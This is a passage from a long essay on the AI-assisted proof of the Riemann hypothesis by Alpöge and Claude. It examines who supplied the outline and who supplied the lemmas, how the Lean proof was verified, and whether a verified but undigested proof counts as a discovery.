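|---|---|
| 6 October | A determinant in the style of Stepanov's method |
| 20 October | A turn to a sum over primes closely linked to the Riemann hypothesis |
| 15 November | A breakthrough from combining several methods |
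| 16 November | The generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions |
| 20 November | Release of the Lean proof |

According to thezvi, the first entry refers to an announcement by OpenAI. That would fit Alpöge's remark about recognizing Stepanov's method in one of OpenAI's arguments. If this is right, part of the starting point came from an OpenAI model, and the credit doesn't belong to Alpöge and Claude alone.

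Claude compiled the timeline afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than dated drafts would be. In a footnote that Hindustan Times quotes, Alpöge warns that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his descriptions of them "might make zero sense".

### What others can confirm

Nobody outside the project has been able to verify this division of the work. Cohen and Robinson report that Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or his computing budget, so it is unclear exactly who did what. They still consider it clear that Claude was not working autonomously, because Alpöge's preparation allowed him to steer it. The mathematician Steven Strogatz reached a similar conclusion in a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, comparing Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". These outside readings of Alpöge's note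 are reasonable, but they are not independent findings about the sessions.

Two other documents from Anthropic are more specific about who did what, though neither covers the November proof as a whole. In a paper on the zeta function dated 10 August 2026, Claude, its author, states that the argument and its verification are its own, and that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation (Claude, 2026). The word "guided" leaves open how much of the outline came from Sumner. Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

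Anthropic has also published an account of one long session on the Riemann hypothesis, based partly on the session's complete logs. The session lasted 54 hours over three days and involved one person and an AI coordinator, which did almost no mathematics itself. The coordinator launched other AI instances and gave each a written brief with a target, the objects to use, earlier reports to read and usually a forecast of the outcome. So the work was divided into planning and filling in, but AI systems did much of both.

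Each brief also required a control case, a function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail. If an argument also works for that function, it must contain a mistake. This check can expose a bad outline long before anyone has proved its lemmas, and it takes much less work than finishing the proof.

The same account is a reason to be cautious about assigning credit. Its compilers marked two places where the coordinator's later summaries misattributed something and were corrected from the logs. Claude's timeline for the November proof may contain similar errors, and there are no public logs to check it against.

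### Where the difficulty of the proof lies

People have since reconstructed an outline of the proof from the Lean code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and describes it as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood transformations. The estimate concerns sums over primes like this one:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

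where n runs up to y and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Each zero ρ of the zeta function contributes a term −y^ρ/(ρ(ρ − 1)) to G(y). If ρ has real part 1/2, the term oscillates with a height that grows like √y. If ρ had real part 3/4, the height would grow like y^(3/4), and G(y) would keep rising far above √y.

So it is enough to show that such sums never rise much above √y. The proof shows this for combinations of similar sums, and only when y lies in certain ranges, from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y. An analytic argument then shows that no zeros have real part above 1/2. Since the zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, none have real part below 1/2 either.

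The hard estimate uses the chain of theta lifts, Galois representations and methods from Iwasawa theory. In his guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) also locates the difficulty in this estimate. He describes a 265-page draft that deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. The draft reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them, and relies on the Lean code for the missing parts.

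This structure favours the hard-lemma view. Mathematicians already understood why a bound on such a sum would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not know how to prove it. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The parts of the proof that people understand so far look more like a new connection, since theta lifts and Stepanov's method both already existed.

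A defender of the outline can reply that the chain is an outline of how to prove the bound. To judge this by the earlier rule, we would need to know what plan was on record when Claude began work on each part. Alpöge says he guided the work from the toy setting to the right analogous situation, which suggests he supplied at least some of the plan. We don't know how specific his plan was, or whether Claude followed or replaced it.

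### How mathematicians checked the proof

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof. They confirmed that Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, that the library compiles, that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Two independent tools compared the statements. Several checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

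Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November the official comparison tool had not finished with the main proof, and that Kevin Buzzard was waiting for it to finish. Rubinstein ran his own checks and found no errors. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and one independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them.

Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version that proves these theorems in about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million. Rubinstein reported the next day that this version had passed the official comparison and that six kernels had accepted it. More than 99 per cent of the original code was unnecessary, so its length is weak evidence of how many ideas the proof contains or who had them.

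Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the situation around the start of December. Nobody had found a serious error. Projects had produced explanations of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI had written much of them and no independent person had reviewed them in full. Axiom Math had announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain number fields. The extension assumed three results as axioms, which people still had to check against the published theorems.

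The formal proof was therefore secure, but mathematicians had not yet fully absorbed the argument. Whether an unread proof counts as a discovery is a separate question from whether it is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize will also take longer, because at least two years must pass after publication and mathematicians must generally accept the solution, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

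### Masullo's separate draft

On the same day as Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public an unfinished proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. It is 900 pages long according to Understanding AI and 940 according to thezvi. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* points out that there is no Lean version, so it was too early to say whether the proof holds.

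Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the draft credible and without major gaps, and said its approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's. Masullo himself said it was not ready for submission. If the proof is correct, Masullo alone will have supplied both the outline and the lemmas, and mathematicians will have a rare chance to compare a human outline with an AI-assisted one for the same theorem. Until then, the draft shows only that a specialist thought this approach worth twelve years of work.

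Conrad also said that Masullo avoided AI partly because he, like some other mathematicians, did not fully trust these systems with his ideas. He worried that a model might produce a proof without due credit. This worry makes it harder to collect evidence of who contributed what, since people who fear losing credit have a reason to keep their drafts private.

### Which results fit the claim

The table sets out who did what, as far as the public accounts go.

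| Result | Approach | Decisive step | Details | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196 | AI | AI | AI and people | Lean |
| Unit-distance conjecture | OpenAI's model, on OpenAI's account | The same model | The same model | Lean |
| Jacobian conjecture | Unclear | Anthropic's model | Almost none needed | Direct calculation |
| OpenAI's October release | Unclear for most manuscripts | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's model | Lean for many manuscripts |
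| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge in part, with Claude | Claude for the chain's length, otherwise unclear | Mostly Claude | Lean and several independent kernels |

Problem 1196 and the unit-distance conjecture count against the claim that people write the outlines. In each case, the new idea was a choice of approach, and it came from an AI system. Both cases support the view that discovery lies in the outline, since once someone had the approach, the rest was either within a specialist's reach or already in the literature.

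Of the five cases, the Riemann hypothesis comes closest to the claimed division of labour, because Alpöge chose a direction after years of preparation and an AI system did most of the technical work. But that work was not routine, since by his account it included ideas that left him in awe, in fields he had not mastered. Even if a complete record showed that he had written the whole outline, the case would still count against the second half of the claim, that the technical work is routine.

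We can't tell from the public record who supplied the ideas in the other two cases. We don't know how anyone narrowed the search for the Jacobian counterexample, and OpenAI's release is too large and too little studied to judge as a whole. The clearest examples of people planning and machines filling in the details are still formalizations of existing proofs, such as Alexeev's work with Sol.

Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit when people credit their models with discoveries, and Alpöge published his proof the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. He denies any connection, and he had a personal reason to claim more of the credit than he did. His account may well be accurate, but it is one participant's recollection of six weeks in which, he says, he did not follow all of the mathematics.

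Specialists could settle much of this if Anthropic released Alpöge's prompts and Claude's replies from before the chain of theta lifts first appeared. They could then see whether he had described the chain, hinted at it or only named the problem it was meant to solve.

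## Whether a verified proof that nobody can summarize is a discovery

When Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, experts could describe its strategy before anyone had checked the details. With the Riemann hypothesis, the checking came first. Several independent programs had accepted the Lean proof by the next day, but Levent Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the discovery has already been made or will come only when someone can explain why the theorem is true.

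Mathematicians used to generate, verify, and digest proofs more or less together. Digesting a proof means working out its main ideas so that other people can follow and reuse them. AI systems can now often generate proofs, and Lean can verify them. The disagreement is about whether a proof must also be digested to count as a discovery.

### Understanding as the aim of mathematics

The best-known argument for judging mathematical progress by human understanding is in William Thurston's 1993 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston, a geometer and Fields medalist, asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics instead of how they prove theorems. He compares measuring progress in theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes and then finding that a list of answers was not what one wanted.

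Thurston's evidence comes from his own career. Early on, he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject because he was using up its open problems. Thurston thinks plenty of approachable questions remained. He thinks people stayed away because outsiders found his papers very hard to learn from, and because he believed at the time that others mainly wanted answers. For his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he wrote notes that tried to convey how he actually thought, and sent them to about 1,200 people. Many seminars studied them, though some spent three weeks on the details of one section.

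This is one person's recollection, and the two subjects also differed in ways other than how he explained them. Still, it is an example of a field that shrank after someone proved important theorems in it.

Thurston's essay was also a defence of his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his geometrization theorem as an example of speculative mathematics, because he had never published a full proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. Thurston was defending a theorem that he understood but had not fully written down. Applying his argument to the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis extends it to the opposite situation, because that proof is complete but nobody understands all of it.

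Terence Tao made a related argument about AI in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released its manuscripts. The Indian Express reports that he described open problems as "lighthouses", which guide exploration rather than serve as destinations. He argued that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution, and that automated tools may reach the solution before anyone has explored the alternatives. Prime gaps are a good example. If a machine had produced an opaque proof in 2005 that infinitely many prime gaps fall below some fixed bound, people would have had less reason to look for the better weights that James Maynard later found.

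The events of autumn 2026 support Tao less clearly. Alpöge seems to have recognized an old method in one of OpenAI's arguments and used it as a starting point for the Riemann hypothesis within weeks. A fast solution can therefore lead to new exploration if somebody understands it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, similarly expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the new ideas in the October results if they understood them.

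Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, imagines an extreme case in a February 2026 essay on mathematics in the Library of Babel. Superintelligent AI systems have filled a library with every possible proof, so nobody can create a new one. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that Litt thinks mathematicians in this library would be excited and get straight to work. He says his job would not change, because it is already "to try to understand things". The only work left would be choosing proofs to read and working out how they go.

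Real AI output was much messier than this when Litt wrote. In the first round of First Proof, a test on ten lemmas from unpublished papers, AI systems solved perhaps eight, at least in part, but Litt says they also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Lean can identify the correct proofs, but only among those that someone has formalized. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing its October results because of a sign error in one of them. According to The Indian Express, it listed Lean versions for 300 of the 719 remaining results.

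### When a specialist cannot find the strategy

One of the October manuscripts concerns the axiom of choice, which says that we can pick one element from each set in any collection of nonempty sets. This axiom implies the partition principle, which says that a set can't be divided into more parts than it has elements. The implication holds because picking one element from each part matches every part with a different element. For over a century, nobody knew whether the partition principle also implies the axiom of choice. OpenAI announced that it does not.

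Asaf Karagila, a set theorist who has worked on the axiom of choice for more than 15 years, had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) explains why he will not send one. He can usually get a good idea of a paper's strategy by skimming it if it is in his area, but he could not do this with the paper presenting the proof. He did not look at the Lean code because it was enormous and he knows little about using Lean. He does not plan to study the paper either. He thinks authors are responsible for being clear, and he compares releasing hundreds of badly written solutions at once to a denial-of-service attack on people who have students and research of their own.

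Some readers thought Karagila's refusal to read the code was a reason to disregard everything else he had written. He answered them in a further post, "Why I don't trust Lean code from AI". But his complaint about the paper stands even if the theorem is correct. Reading the code line by line would be a poor way to check the proof, since the kernel does that better, and a slow way to find the main idea. However, he looked only briefly at the paper, so his experience does not show that a patient specialist would learn nothing from it.

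Other mathematicians had similar trouble with OpenAI's 166-page manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations. Two weeks after its release, Maynard told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

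### The case for counting the proof alone

The opposing view is that the discovery is complete once we know that the theorem is true. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that Thurston had steered the discussion away from key issues, including the goal of putting proofs in the written record. They quote his remark that experts quickly came to believe Wiles's proof because of its high-level ideas. Thurston's essay reached its editors in October 1993, and in December Wiles acknowledged a gap in the proof. Experts who understood the outline had believed an incomplete proof, which Lean's kernel would have rejected. Since understanding can be badly wrong without verification, we have good reason to value a verified proof even when nobody understands it.

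A true theorem is also useful to people who can't follow its proof. As Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* notes, mathematicians have produced a large body of results that hold only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Lowell Schoenfeld proved one of them in 1976. If the hypothesis holds, then for every x from 2,657 upwards, the number of primes up to x differs from the standard estimate, the integral of 1/log t up to x, by less than

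√x log x/(8π).

A verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make Schoenfeld's bound on the error in estimating the number of primes up to x unconditional, and nobody would have to understand the proof's theta lifts to use it. For x = 10²⁰ the bound is about 18 billion, while the number of primes is about 2.2 × 10¹⁸. Arithmetic geometers likewise relied for decades on Norbert Roby's theorem about divided powers without rereading his proof.

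How much we learn from being told only whether a conjecture is true depends on what people expected. Understanding AI points out that most mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Confirmation therefore surprised few of them, and they mainly lacked the reason it was true. The Jacobian and unit-distance conjectures turned out to be false, which was news in itself.

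Defenders of this view can also cite the four colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation that caused much controversy. Mathematicians now accept the theorem, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of it in 2005. Thurston thought that the controversy had little to do with doubt about the result and came from a wish to understand a proof as well as to know that the theorem is true. If so, a formal proof can remove any remaining doubt without satisfying that wish.

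The four colour theorem is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because people could outline its proof from the start. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If one of its countries has at most three neighbours, we can merge it into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use. So the smallest map cannot contain such a country. Appel and Haken found a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries such that this map would have to contain at least one. A computer confirmed that it cannot contain any of them.

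The four colour proof has a short outline and a huge number of similar lemmas. It is one of the best historical examples of people writing an outline and a machine filling it in. It shows that mathematicians can accept a proof whose details nobody has read, but it is weaker evidence about a proof whose plan nobody can fully explain.

Another reply is that AI systems may be able to digest proofs themselves. Aaronson wants to keep human understanding central to mathematics, but concedes that the argument from usefulness fails for anyone willing to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the product of mathematical work is understanding, that theorems and proofs are only its residue, and that machines can mass-produce only the residue. But he defines "understanding" as human understanding, so his conclusion follows partly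 from the definition.

Collas also argues, more practically, that AI systems still rely on definitions and explanations that people have built up. He reports hearing from practitioners that companies had to commission new mathematical texts because training on the published literature worked poorly. If that is right, AI systems also benefit when someone digests a proof, though it does not follow that a person has to do it.

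### Extracting an outline from finished code

Software can easily trace which declarations each Lean proof uses and draw the complete dependency graph. But the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis rests on nearly 1.5 million declarations, and the graph does not identify the few that contain the main ideas. Even for the small proof that there is a prime larger than N, the graph includes both the factor lemma and the fact that N! is positive, and someone has to judge that only the factor lemma belongs in an outline. A program could look for lemmas that every route to the theorem passes through, but a routine conversion between two types of number can also have that property.

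Mathematicians were already trying to simplify AI proofs before the Riemann proof appeared. On 5 November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column ran an item called "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs". People have also had some success. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis uses many things that people had toyed with but never put together. Researchers had reached this assessment about six weeks after the proof's release.

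By early December, mathematicians were about halfway through explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They knew the proof's main parts and how they fitted together, but could not yet explain why the hardest part works. The draft that Michael Rubinstein describes still relies on the Lean code for that part, and nobody independent had fully reviewed the two much longer explanations.

Thurston's essay suggests why this last step may be slow. He lists seven ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, a speed and the best linear approximation, and says the differences between them begin to disappear once people translate them into formal definitions. If a particular way of thinking led Claude to a lemma, the code may contain little trace of it. Claude's working notes, if Anthropic still has them, might be a better source for an outline.

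An explanation can also describe a different proof from the one Lean checked. After Anders Hansen's team showed that the two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof do not match, OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A blueprint reduces this risk if its writers link every node to a Lean declaration, but someone still has to compare the prose with the code.

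We could test an outline extracted from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by using the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which has a symmetry like that of the zeta function but has some nontrivial zeros off the critical line. A specialist who has understood the outline should be able to say which step of the proof fails for this function.

### An outline that comes last

The claim that discovery lies in the outline assumes that someone writes the outline first. If a verified proof is enough for a discovery, an AI system that produces valid Lean code without a readable plan has made the whole discovery, and anyone who outlines it afterwards is only explaining it. If a discovery also requires understanding, writing the outline is still part of the discovery even when it comes last. The Liquid Tensor Experiment is a small precedent, since participants wrote much of the blueprint after the Lean code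 and Peter Scholze learned only during the project why his own proof worked.

The earlier tests give different answers about such a late outline. By the test of first appearance, most of the credit goes to whoever or whatever produced the Lean proof, because the ideas were in it before anyone recognized them. The writer of the outline gets credit only for what is new, such as Scholze's explanation. For a withholding test, we could give specialists the Lean proof without the outline and ask them to prove a related theorem. If they succeeded only after someone supplied the outline, the outline contained something they could not get from the Lean proof.

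However, requiring understanding does not mean that only people can do this work. AI systems wrote much of the two long explanations of the Riemann proof, and if specialists can learn the argument from them, AI systems will also have done much of the work of making it understandable.
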